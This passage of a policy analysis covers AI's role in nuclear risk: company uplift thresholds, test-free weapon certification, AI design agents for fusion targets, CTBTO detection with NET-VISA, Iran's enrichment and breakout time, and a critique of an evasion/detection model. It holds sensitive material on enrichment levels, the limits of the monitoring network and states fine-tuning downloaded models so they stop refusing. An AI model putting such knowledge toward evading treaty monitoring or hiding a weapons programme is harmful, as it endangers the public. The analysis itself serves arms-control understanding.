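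In a second trial, experts wrote a full laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with the model made fewer critical mistakes than those without it, but still averaged 6.6 out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a sign of a higher level of danger, and it judged that the model fell short of that level. The company had lowered this threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts. So even in biology, where uplift is easiest to measure, a company has to use judgement to decide how much is too much.

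Both trials graded written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested practical work instead, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that a model can improve a plan without making a beginner much better at carrying it out. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since the participants, tasks and models were all different. It may not hold for today's models, which are more than a year newer.

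A nuclear version of these trials would be hard to run. Researchers could repeat Livermore's Nth Country Experiment with one team that uses AI and one that doesn't. But that could again take years, and two teams are too few to separate the effect of the AI from the physicists' talent. Trials of ordinary machining or reactor modelling would be easier, but would measure only parts of the work.

### The case against ranking nuclear risk last

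Anthropic went further than OpenAI in February 2026. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which earlier versions covered. The policy has one threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that help better-resourced teams make new and far deadlier ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company didn't explain the change, and suggest that it may now consider nuclear and radiological weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

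The policy took effect three days before the federal order, so the order was not the reason. Anthropic (2026) announced changes for later versions, up to May, but none of them restored the threshold. The company still covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate document that it publishes to comply with Californian law. As at OpenAI, legal requirements keep nuclear risk among the threats the company covers, even though its own policy has demoted it.

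One objection to this ranking is that it reflects how easy each risk is to test rather than how dangerous it is. It makes sense for a company to focus its staff on the risks it can measure, but the public may take the resulting list as an estimate of which risks are largest, even though no published test shows that nuclear uplift is small.

The thresholds also focus on the wrong actors for nuclear weapons. They are about novices and small teams, which suits biology, where a small team might be enough. The more realistic nuclear danger is a state that has fissile material, or could make it, but lacks competent designers or engineers. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold fitted the nuclear problem well, but the 2026 rewrite removed it.

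Anthropic's current policy has one indirect substitute, a separate threshold for models that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The policy gives weapons development as an example. For now, though, the company's tests for this threshold cover only AI research. A model could become very useful to weapon designers before reaching it, or be less useful to them than its skill in AI research would suggest.

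The results from Hong and colleagues also narrow the gap a little. People put biology first partly because they expect AI to supply the missing knowledge and the attacker to do the rest. If a lack of practical skill stops most novices in biology too, AI's effect on biological terrorism may be smaller than written tests suggest. The possible death toll from a pandemic is still a strong reason to give biology priority.

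The best argument for the companies' ranking is that they could do little to stop a state from using AI in its weapons programme. A government could download a model and run it on its own computers, where no company's classifier would screen the questions. It could also train the model further to stop it from refusing. That justifies a company focusing its limited effort on blocking terrorists, but it doesn't justify leaving nuclear uplift unmeasured, because intelligence agencies would want to know how much time such a model could save a state. The NNSA has the classified information needed to measure this, and it can test downloadable models without partnering with the companies that made them.

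## Simulated and real nuclear tests

AI might also let a government avoid testing its nuclear weapons. In a nuclear test, a state sets off a nuclear explosion to find out how a device behaves. A successful test gives designers confidence in the design and provides measurements for checking their computer models. It also sends a political signal, as the Indian and Pakistani tests did when they took place within weeks of each other in 1998. A simulation sends no such signal because nobody outside the laboratory sees it, so AI could replace at most the technical part of a test.

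Weapons laboratories do other work that people also call testing. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium or another weapon material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a simulation, a computer solves equations for how a device would behave. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) also describes "hydronuclear" tests, which start a growing chain reaction but release very little energy. The United States carried some out between 1958 and 1961, and none released more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The United States now interprets the test-ban treaty as forbidding them.

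### Certifying weapons without explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has carried out none since. It relies instead on stockpile stewardship, a programme that Congress set up to keep the weapons "safe, secure, and reliable" without underground tests, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* (2021). The programme works roughly as follows:

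1. Technicians examine individual warheads for signs of ageing, a process that NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* calls surveillance. They also fly warheads whose nuclear parts they have replaced with instruments.
2. Scientists measure how any change they find affects the material, using experiments that cause no nuclear explosion.
3. Designers simulate the effect on the whole weapon, with computer codes that they have checked against past nuclear tests.
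4. They compare the possible loss of performance with the weapon's margin, meaning how far it is from failing.
5. Rival teams look for mistakes. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command then each report on whether the country needs a nuclear test.

Suppose a hypothetical part still works at 70% of its original strength, and designers estimate that ageing has reduced it to 95%, give or take five points. Even the worst case, 90%, is far above 70%, so the designers would learn little from a test. According to an NNSA (2022) fact sheet, the laboratory directors had concluded every year for 25 years that they needed no further underground tests.

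Miller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, argues that tests were never the main basis for confidence. The United States could not afford enough of them to measure reliability statistically, and it rarely tested a weapon the way it meant to use it. Instruments also recorded little of what happened inside the device, so designers had to work out the details by simulation.

Old test data are still essential, because they show whether a simulation is right. For decades, Livermore's codes seemed to show that real tests had violated the conservation of energy. Scientists solved this only after testing had ended, with better theory, simulations and experiments. Older codes also needed different adjustments for different tests, even within one family of designs. Computers are now about ten million times more powerful than they were 30 years ago, and current codes can match broad categories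 of warhead, but Miller says that no single approach yet reproduces every past test. The NNSA told Congress that Livermore's El Capitan, which can do 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, runs full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons.

Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks stewardship is not enough. In a 2025 paper, he compared it to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first. Miller replies that the weapons are hardly new, and compares them to a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. But he admits that the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from any they have tested.

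Schneider also says the laboratories have a vested interest in stewardship, which pays for their computers and lasers. That is a fair reason to be cautious about a former director's verdict. But Miller has changed his mind since 1992, when he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent. He now wants an outside review with access to the secret data, which last happened in 1999.

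### Surrogate models and fusion targets

AI is used in this work mainly to build surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. Engineers run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train a model to predict its output. The model can then estimate the result for a new input almost immediately. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, describe a surrogate that takes about two microseconds to do what the original code does in five minutes, which makes it about 150 million times faster.

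A surrogate is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data. For example, a surrogate trained on a simulated kettle between 20°C and 90°C, where each minute of heating adds 20 degrees, will correctly predict a temperature of 85°C. For a longer heating time, it may predict 130°C, because its training data didn't include boiling. More runs of the simulation would fix this only if the simulation itself includes boiling. If its programmers left boiling out, the surrogate would reproduce that error.

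The weapons laboratories have commercial language models on classified computers, but the results they publish are mostly about fusion energy. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it fuses. Shachar and colleagues built MADA, a team of AI agents, to design these capsules. A researcher describes the goal in ordinary English. One agent plans the work, others set up simulations and run them on a supercomputer, and another trains a surrogate model on the results. A typical surrogate learns from about 3,000 simulations, and training it takes an hour on four processors.

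In their main demonstration, the agents varied five features of a capsule. They tried 20 designs in each round, then used the surrogate's graphs to choose the next 20. The early designs varied widely, but by the ninth round all 20 were above the calculated threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel keeps itself burning. *URSA* (2025) describes a simpler system from Los Alamos. Its agent proposed a capsule, ran a fusion code on it, and was then told ten times to find a design with a higher yield.

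These agents automate much of a designer's routine work, but neither demonstration included a physical experiment. Shachar and colleagues say that a conventional optimisation program would also have improved their capsule. To use MADA for real experiments, they would have to calibrate it against measurements, estimate its uncertainty and correct for differences between simulation and reality.

NIF's history shows how large those differences can be. Its scientists hoped to achieve ignition by 2012, and their simulations predicted that they would, but they didn't succeed until December 2022. Before that shot, a Livermore machine-learning model that combined simulations with data from earlier shots gave it a better than 70% chance of igniting. Machine learning was therefore very useful once there were real results to correct it. The earlier simulations were wrong even though the laboratory had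 decades of nuclear test data, so a new weapons programme could easily make a similar mistake.

### Which states could do without a test

AI is most useful for simulation in an established nuclear state, which has the data to check it. Such a state can use surrogate models to examine many more possible changes to a warhead, and might then trust designs further from the ones it has tested. Miller calls overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories, and a fast, fluent design assistant could increase that risk. He gives the example of a team he joined in 1974, which was working on a design with new concepts that the available software could not handle. The design did not perform as expected. The team then designed, built and successfully tested a completely different one within about four months.

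A new nuclear state has no test data of its own. It could train a surrogate model on its own simulations, but it would have little way of knowing whether those simulations were right. Subcritical experiments and published physics would help with individual materials but would not show how a complete weapon behaves. AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing compact or thermonuclear warheads, the designs for which the state would most want a substitute.

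AI could still reduce the number of tests. Miller says that as American simulations and experiments improved, designers needed far fewer tests to develop a new concept, provided it resembled earlier ones. A new nuclear state might manage with two tests instead of five, after learning what it could from the first. That would give other countries fewer explosions to study, though even one test would reveal the programme.

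AI changes almost nothing for a state content with a crude design. A government that accepts a heavy, inefficient weapon and some risk of failure can skip testing without help from AI, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb and South Africa apparently did.

### The dispute over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests to match what other countries were doing. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

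Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In August 2026 Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was still warning that a single test could lead to others and to an arms race. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a similar warning from Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organisation. He added that a country might test for the first time.

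Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought full American nuclear tests would backfire, because other countries would test too and catch up in nuclear knowledge. The test record supports their view, since China has carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,054. Ten more tests each would increase China's total by 22% and the American total by less than 1%. Better simulation probably strengthens their argument, because a country with good computers and little test data has the most to learn from each new explosion.

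Miller objects to nuclear testing because of its cost. The United States spent $548 million on testing in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's dollars, and he expects it would now cost considerably more. The NNSA's whole budget for research, testing and engineering is $3.28 billion, so regular tests would take money from the experiments and simulations that he thinks are more informative.

### The treaty and its monitoring network

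The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. It opened for signature in 1996, and 187 states have signed it. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network.

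The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 321 planned stations, of which 293 were certified at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

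The first three types can locate an explosion within hours, but they cannot prove that it was nuclear. Radioactive material can prove this, although it may take days or weeks to drift to a station. The stations send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, where software produces a list of possible events and analysts correct it. The organisation then gives its data to member states, and each government decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

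### How NET-VISA finds events

The data centre's hardest routine task is association, or working out which signals came from the same event. A seismic station records an "arrival" when the ground suddenly starts to move more than usual. The network records many thousands of arrivals a day, and at some stages as many as 90% are noise. The older software, Global Association, looked for groups of arrivals that could have come from one place at one time. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reported that Global Association missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and that about half of the events it listed were false.

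Their own system, NET-VISA, starts from a description of how events cause signals and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{events} \mid \text{signals}) \propto P(\text{events}) \times P(\text{signals} \mid \text{events})$$

The term $P(\text{events})$, called the prior, is how likely a set of events is before considering the signals. NET-VISA estimates it from past records, in which about 4.6 events occur each hour, small events are much more common than large ones, and most events happen in known earthquake zones. The other term on the right is how likely those events were to produce the signals the stations recorded. It depends on how fast waves travel, how much they weaken on the way, and how sensitive and noisy each station is.

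The software proposes an event that could explain some of the arrivals, then adjusts the event's position, time and size to test whether it explains them better. It also moves arrivals from one event to another. It deletes any event that explains the signals less well than noise does, and repeats the process until it has the most probable list of events it can find.

NET-VISA also uses the fact that a station detected nothing, which Global Association did not. For example, three distant stations might record arrivals that fit an explosion in a certain place, while a nearer station that would normally detect 95% of such explosions is working but records nothing. The nearer station had a 5% chance of recording nothing if the explosion was real, and nearly a 100% chance if it was not. The missing detection therefore reduces the odds of an explosion to about a twentieth of what they would be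 based on the three arrivals alone.

Arora and colleagues tested the system on a week of recordings it had not been trained on, and checked its results against the analysts' corrected list of 832 events.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all events found | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Share found at magnitude 2 to 3 (36 events) | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| Share found above magnitude 4 (164 events) | 86.6% | 92.1% |
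| Average error in location | 99 km | 97 km |

NET-VISA thus missed about 96 events, compared with about 252 for the older system, Global Association, without listing more false ones. The comparison slightly favours NET-VISA, because it could use some stations to propose events, while Global Association could use those stations only to confirm them. But some of NET-VISA's "false" events were real ones that the analysts had overlooked. When Arora and colleagues checked NET-VISA against a more detailed American earthquake catalogue, it had found 14.4% of the catalogue's events in the continental United States, while the analysts' list included 3%. Most of the events NET-VISA missed were very small.

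The data centre's own trials gave similar results, but it introduced the system slowly. Since 2018 its analysts have used NET-VISA as a second source, after working through the older software's list. In a year of regular use, NET-VISA found about 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for the older software. But analysts still left out more than half of the events NET-VISA proposed, only slightly fewer than before. In 2025 the member states' technical experts agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead, according to the CTBTO. The approved version uses priors from a much longer period. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) puts it at roughly five to ten years of data.

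Further machine learning could reduce false events. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, studied 587,407 events that the older software had listed over ten years, of which experts had rejected more than 58%. They trained classifiers to predict the experts' decisions, based partly on whether the right stations had detected each event. When they set the classifiers to keep 95% of real events, a simple one that analysts could easily understand removed 59% of the false events, and a more complex one removed 72%.

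This would save analysts a lot of work, but losing 5% of real events is a serious drawback. The test year had 61,658 events. If the usual share of these were false, the complex classifier would remove about 26,000 false events and nearly 1,300 real ones. Almost all of the real ones would be earthquakes, but a treaty monitor cannot assume that every one is. The data centre could avoid the problem by using the classifier to decide which events analysts review first. The classifier may also save less work now, because Cohen and colleagues used the older software's list and NET-VISA already takes silent stations into account.

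### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Once analysts know that a seismic event is real, they have to determine what caused it. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce stronger compression waves relative to shear waves, which shake the ground sideways. They also happen near the surface, so an event 50 km down is almost certainly an earthquake. Seismologists used these differences long before machine learning, which can combine many of them at once.

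*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compared seven methods for sorting events into seven classes, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions, collapses and several kinds of earthquake. The best method classified 93.5% of events correctly. Analysts confirm around 40,000 events a year, so a 6.5% error rate would mean 2,600 mistakes a year. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on the rarest class, nuclear explosions. Even if a classifier wrongly labelled only one non-nuclear event in a thousand as a nuclear test, it would raise about 40 false alarms a year, compared with six declared nuclear tests so far this century.

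### The six North Korean tests

North Korea carried out all six tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The network detected every one, as the CTBTO (2025) pointed out on the day of Trump's announcement. The 2006 test was the hardest to detect. Its seismic magnitude was only 4.1, and its yield was probably below one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT). The 2017 explosion was more than a hundred times as powerful.

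These tests are a good check on NET-VISA's main weakness. Because the system treats events as more likely in earthquake zones, it might miss an explosion where earthquakes are rare, such as at the North Korean test site. Arora and colleagues guarded against this by giving every place on Earth a small chance of an event. When the data centre ran NET-VISA on its 2013 recordings, the unusual location lowered the score of that year's North Korean test by only about 13 points, and the signals were so clear that the total was still about 820.

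The older software also detected all six North Korean tests, so they do not show that NET-VISA is better at finding nuclear explosions. Its advantage is in detecting weaker events, and there are no confirmed recent nuclear tests that weak to check it on. North Korea announced its tests, so they cannot show how often the network would miss a test that a government kept secret.

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes SIGVISA, a successor to NET-VISA that works with full recordings instead of a list of arrivals. One station's recordings of five events at the North Korean site look very similar because the waves travelled through the same rock, so software can use an old recording as a template to find a weaker event in the same place. This would help detect a seventh North Korean test, but there would be no template for a country's first test at a new site.

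### Radioactive xenon

Seismic evidence alone cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. The best confirmation is often radioactive xenon, a gas that forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out of the ground and drift for thousands of kilometres. The network clearly linked xenon to only two of the North Korean tests. A Canadian station detected it about two weeks after the 2006 test, and a Japanese station detected it 55 days after the 2013 test.

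Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so detecting it does not prove that a test took place. Analysts compare the amounts of different xenon isotopes, which decay at different speeds, and use weather models to trace the air back to its possible sources. The CTBTO has been measuring the normal xenon background since 2008, and in 2025 it had three mobile detectors in Japan doing this.

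Machine learning could help distinguish unusual xenon readings from the background, but it has made less progress here than in seismology. The CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* (2026) listed AI for xenon analysis as a subject for discussion. Models can learn from many years of civil xenon measurements, but there are again very few examples from confirmed underground tests.

### What the network can detect

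Floyd overstated the network's abilities in his October 2025 statement when he said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet." The CTBTO itself has put the limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. That is better than the one kiloton the network's designers planned for, and the network can detect much smaller events in well-covered regions. Better software can lower the limit somewhat, but a station cannot record a signal that is weaker than the noise around it.

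In February 2026 an American official accused China of having carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. The CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but this does not rule out an explosion below the network's detection limit. Doubts about monitoring were also one reason the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

For such cases, the treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion and look for physical evidence, but only once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO chose Namibia to host a full practice inspection in 2026, the organization's first since 2014.

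## Breakout time and hidden weapons programmes

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. It does not include the time needed to build the weapon, so a claim that a country is "two weeks from a bomb" usually means that it could produce the material in two weeks.

American estimates for Iran range from less than two weeks to up to three years, but they are compatible because they measure the time to different end points. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the fissile material for a nuclear weapon in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make the weapon itself. In June 2025 CNN reported that American intelligence expected Iran to need up to three years to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target.

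Breakout time is only one part of nuclear latency, which is the ability a state has to build a weapon before it decides to build one. Japan has several tonnes of separated plutonium at home, so it would need to produce little or no fissile material, but it would still have to design and build a weapon. South Africa was in the opposite position in 1977, with a device ready but no uranium to put in it. Analysts call a country a threshold state if it could build a weapon soon after deciding to, but no treaty defines the threshold.

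### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes several ways in which states pursue nuclear weapons, and Allison and Herzog use three of them. A hedging state develops its abilities through lawful civil work and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. A hiding state works on a weapon in secret and hopes to finish before anyone can stop it. A sprinting state builds one as fast as it can, with little concern for secrecy. Narang also describes "sheltered pursuit", in which a powerful ally protects the state from the consequences.

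States can switch between these strategies. Allison and Herzog expect a hedging state to consider hiding if detection gets weaker, and a hiding state to sprint if it fears exposure. AI would help each strategy differently. A sprinting state needs speed, a hiding state mainly needs concealment, and a hedging state could use AI to learn more from work it is already allowed to do.

Iran has probably used more than one strategy. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, while Iran insists that its work has always been peaceful. If the IAEA is right, Iran's strategy until 2003 was hiding. Its later enrichment looks more like hedging, because most of it took place under inspection and went beyond any obvious civil need.

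### Iran's uranium before the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.

| Enriched up to | Uranium in hexafluoride | Uranium-238 atoms per 100 atoms of uranium-235 at that level |
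|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 4,900 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 1,900 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 400 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 67 |

The last column shows why the 60% material matters most. Natural uranium has about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 of uranium-235, and enrichment means removing uranium-238 atoms. At 60% enrichment only 67 are left for every 100 of uranium-235, and at 90%, the usual weapons grade, 11 are left. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but by the industry's standard measure, reaching 60% still takes roughly 99% of the effort of reaching 90%.

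The 440.9 kg stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives a matching estimate, that the stock would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. The 90% enrichment level is itself a convention, since uranium enriched to 60% is already direct-use material.

Published breakout estimates fell as this stock grew. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that breakout would take at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By July 2024, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, estimated it at one or two weeks.

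### What inspectors can verify in late 2026

All these estimates depended on inspectors. To calculate a breakout time, an analyst has to know how much uranium a country has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges are working. For Iran, nobody outside the country can now be sure of any of these.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, and an agreement on new inspections lasted only from September to November. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft US-Iranian memorandum that would require Iran to dilute its enriched uranium. But Iran said that inspectors could visit the enrichment sites only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN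 nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

They had still not done so by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA can also study commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

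The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% uranium survived. The agency cannot confirm this or say where the uranium is. It has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many Iran has. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage. The IAEA cannot verify that either.

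Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran's breakout time could therefore still be a matter of weeks, if it has recovered the uranium and has enough working centrifuges somewhere. If it has neither, breakout could take years. The strikes probably slowed Iran down, but they also made its programme much harder to monitor.

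### Where AI could save time

AI could do little to shorten a breakout time of two weeks. The uranium has to pass through the enrichment machines, and even a 20% improvement in their output would save only two or three days. AI could help more with rebuilding a damaged enrichment programme, which is a larger engineering task, or with the months or years of work on the weapon itself. A state can do some of the weapon design before it has decided to build anything, so AI could also increase its nuclear latency without changing its breakout time.

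How much AI helps would still depend on the organisation using it. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace at which militaries can absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risks than the pace at which AI improves. Weapons programmes probably absorb it no faster than militaries do, because they are secretive and often badly managed.

For other governments, the time that matters is what remains after they notice:

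$$\text{warning time} = \text{time to finish the weapon} - \text{time until detection}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon takes 12 months to build and intelligence agencies notice the programme after 3. Governments then have 9 months to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. If AI shortens the build by 3 months, they have 6. If AI instead delays detection by 6 months, they have 3. If it does both, they have no time, because the agencies notice the programme only when the weapon is finished.

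The evidence that AI could speed up a weapons programme is better than the evidence that it could help hide one, because a better-designed enrichment plant still needs a building, power and supplies. A state with a hidden stock of highly enriched uranium has already completed much of the stage that outsiders watch most closely. Faster weapon design would be more dangerous in that state than in one starting from nothing, because it would shorten the work that remains.

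### A model of evasion and detection

Allison and Herzog's model compares an evasion index, *P*, for states seeking weapons with a detection index, *D*, for the inspectors and intelligence agencies looking for them. The difference, *P* − *D*, is the Relative Advantage Index. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, in arbitrary units, to reflect the common view that detectors are currently ahead.

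Evasion then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, where *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate:

$$P(t) = \frac{120}{1 + 5e^{-gt}}$$

The model has three growth rates:

- Limited AI (*g* = 0.23) has a doubling time of about three years. AI models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student.
- Disruptive AI (*g* = 0.33) has a doubling time of 25 months, based on Moore's law for computer chips and the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models.
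- Transformative AI (*g* = 1.19) has a doubling time of seven months, the rate at which some AI abilities were improving in 2025.

Detection improves in steps, gaining 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. Under a second path, a "moonshot" programme with heavy government investment, it gains 12 points after one year, 10 more after three and another 10 after six. Combining these two paths with three rates of AI growth gives six scenarios.

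The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the indices:

$$\Pr(\text{detection}) = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{0.4(P-D)}}$$

This is equation 5 in the paper. It corrects equation 2, an earlier version with the sign in the exponent reversed, which would make detection more likely as states got better at evading it. The same error appears in an appendix, but the published results fit the corrected version. For the moonshot programme, the 0.4 also rises to 0.6, which makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

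Finally, the model assumes that states start secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5% chance per year. As a check, they count two secret programmes that began after 1991 and were later discovered, which gives a rate of about 0.06. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is then

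$$R = \int_0^{10} 0.05\,[1 - \Pr(\text{detection})]\,dt$$

Each scenario also has an "opportunistic" version, in which more states attempt a weapons programme once hiding one looks easy. The rate of attempts rises towards four times its normal level as evasion's lead passes about 40 points.

| Undetected attempts in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
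| Moonshot detection | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary detection, with opportunism | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Moonshot detection, with opportunism | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

If attempts are independent, an expected 1.44 undetected attempts means about a 76% chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well when AI growth is slow or moderate, but not in the fastest case. There, they would rely more on controlling the technology and giving states fewer reasons to want a weapon.

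### What drives the results

Under the detection formula, the share of attempts caught falls from 98% when detectors lead by 10 points to 12% when they trail by 10. Nearly all the risk therefore comes after evasion overtakes detection, and from then on undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year.

With ordinary detection and no opportunism, evasion is ahead for the last 3.7 years of the decade under Limited AI, 5.6 under Disruptive AI and 8.9 under Transformative AI. Multiplying these by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results. Those results therefore depend mostly on when one index passes the other, which follows from the starting values, growth rates and upgrades that Allison and Herzog chose.

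The claim that the results are stable if the starting gap changes by 20% is true of Transformative AI but not of Limited AI. Starting detection at 56 instead of 50 makes the gap 20% wider and cuts the Limited AI result from 0.17 to about 0.11.

The moonshot's success under Limited AI also depends on the model ending after ten years. Evasion would overtake detection about four months later, and with no further upgrades, the second decade would bring roughly 0.4 undetected attempts. Real governments would probably keep improving their detectors, but in the model evasion can reach 120 while even moonshot detection stops at 82, so evasion always overtakes detection eventually.

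Some of the published numbers don't follow from the published equations. With opportunism and ordinary detection, the equations give about 1.34 for Transformative AI instead of 1.44, and 0.42 for Disruptive AI instead of 0.36. These differences don't change the overall pattern. A more serious error concerns the minimum chance of detection, which is 10% however good evasion becomes. Allison and Herzog report that raising it to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, the risk would fall by only about 6%, because the maximum share of attempts that escape detection would drop from 90% to 85%. This weakens their advice that raising the minimum is one of the most effective things governments could do.

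The growth rates are the least certain part of the model. Allison and Herzog define *P* as the ability to evade detection, but they base two of their three rates on computer chips and general AI progress. The model in effect treats greater technical ability as better concealment. AI models have already passed the graduate-student level at which Limited AI assumed they would stop, but secret enrichment plants have not necessarily become easier to hide at the same pace.

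The model also assumes that detection can only rise. In Iran it fell sharply within weeks, because of a war and a political decision to keep inspectors out, and better algorithms would not have prevented that. Finding a programme does not necessarily end it either. Governments knew about Iran's uranium enriched to 60% for years, and after two rounds of attacks they know less about it than before.

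Allison and Herzog anticipate much of this criticism. They call the model a "heuristic framework" and say it is not meant to predict anything. They accept that it leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and note that faster AI growth still produced more risk when they varied six settings. That result is built into the model, however, because faster growth always makes evasion overtake detection sooner. The model is useful for showing that a single improvement in detection delays the problem without solving it, and that the risk could grow quickly if several states reacted to the same opportunity. Its figures of 0.40 and 1.44 should not be treated as estimates of what will happen.

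### AI advice on whether to build a weapon

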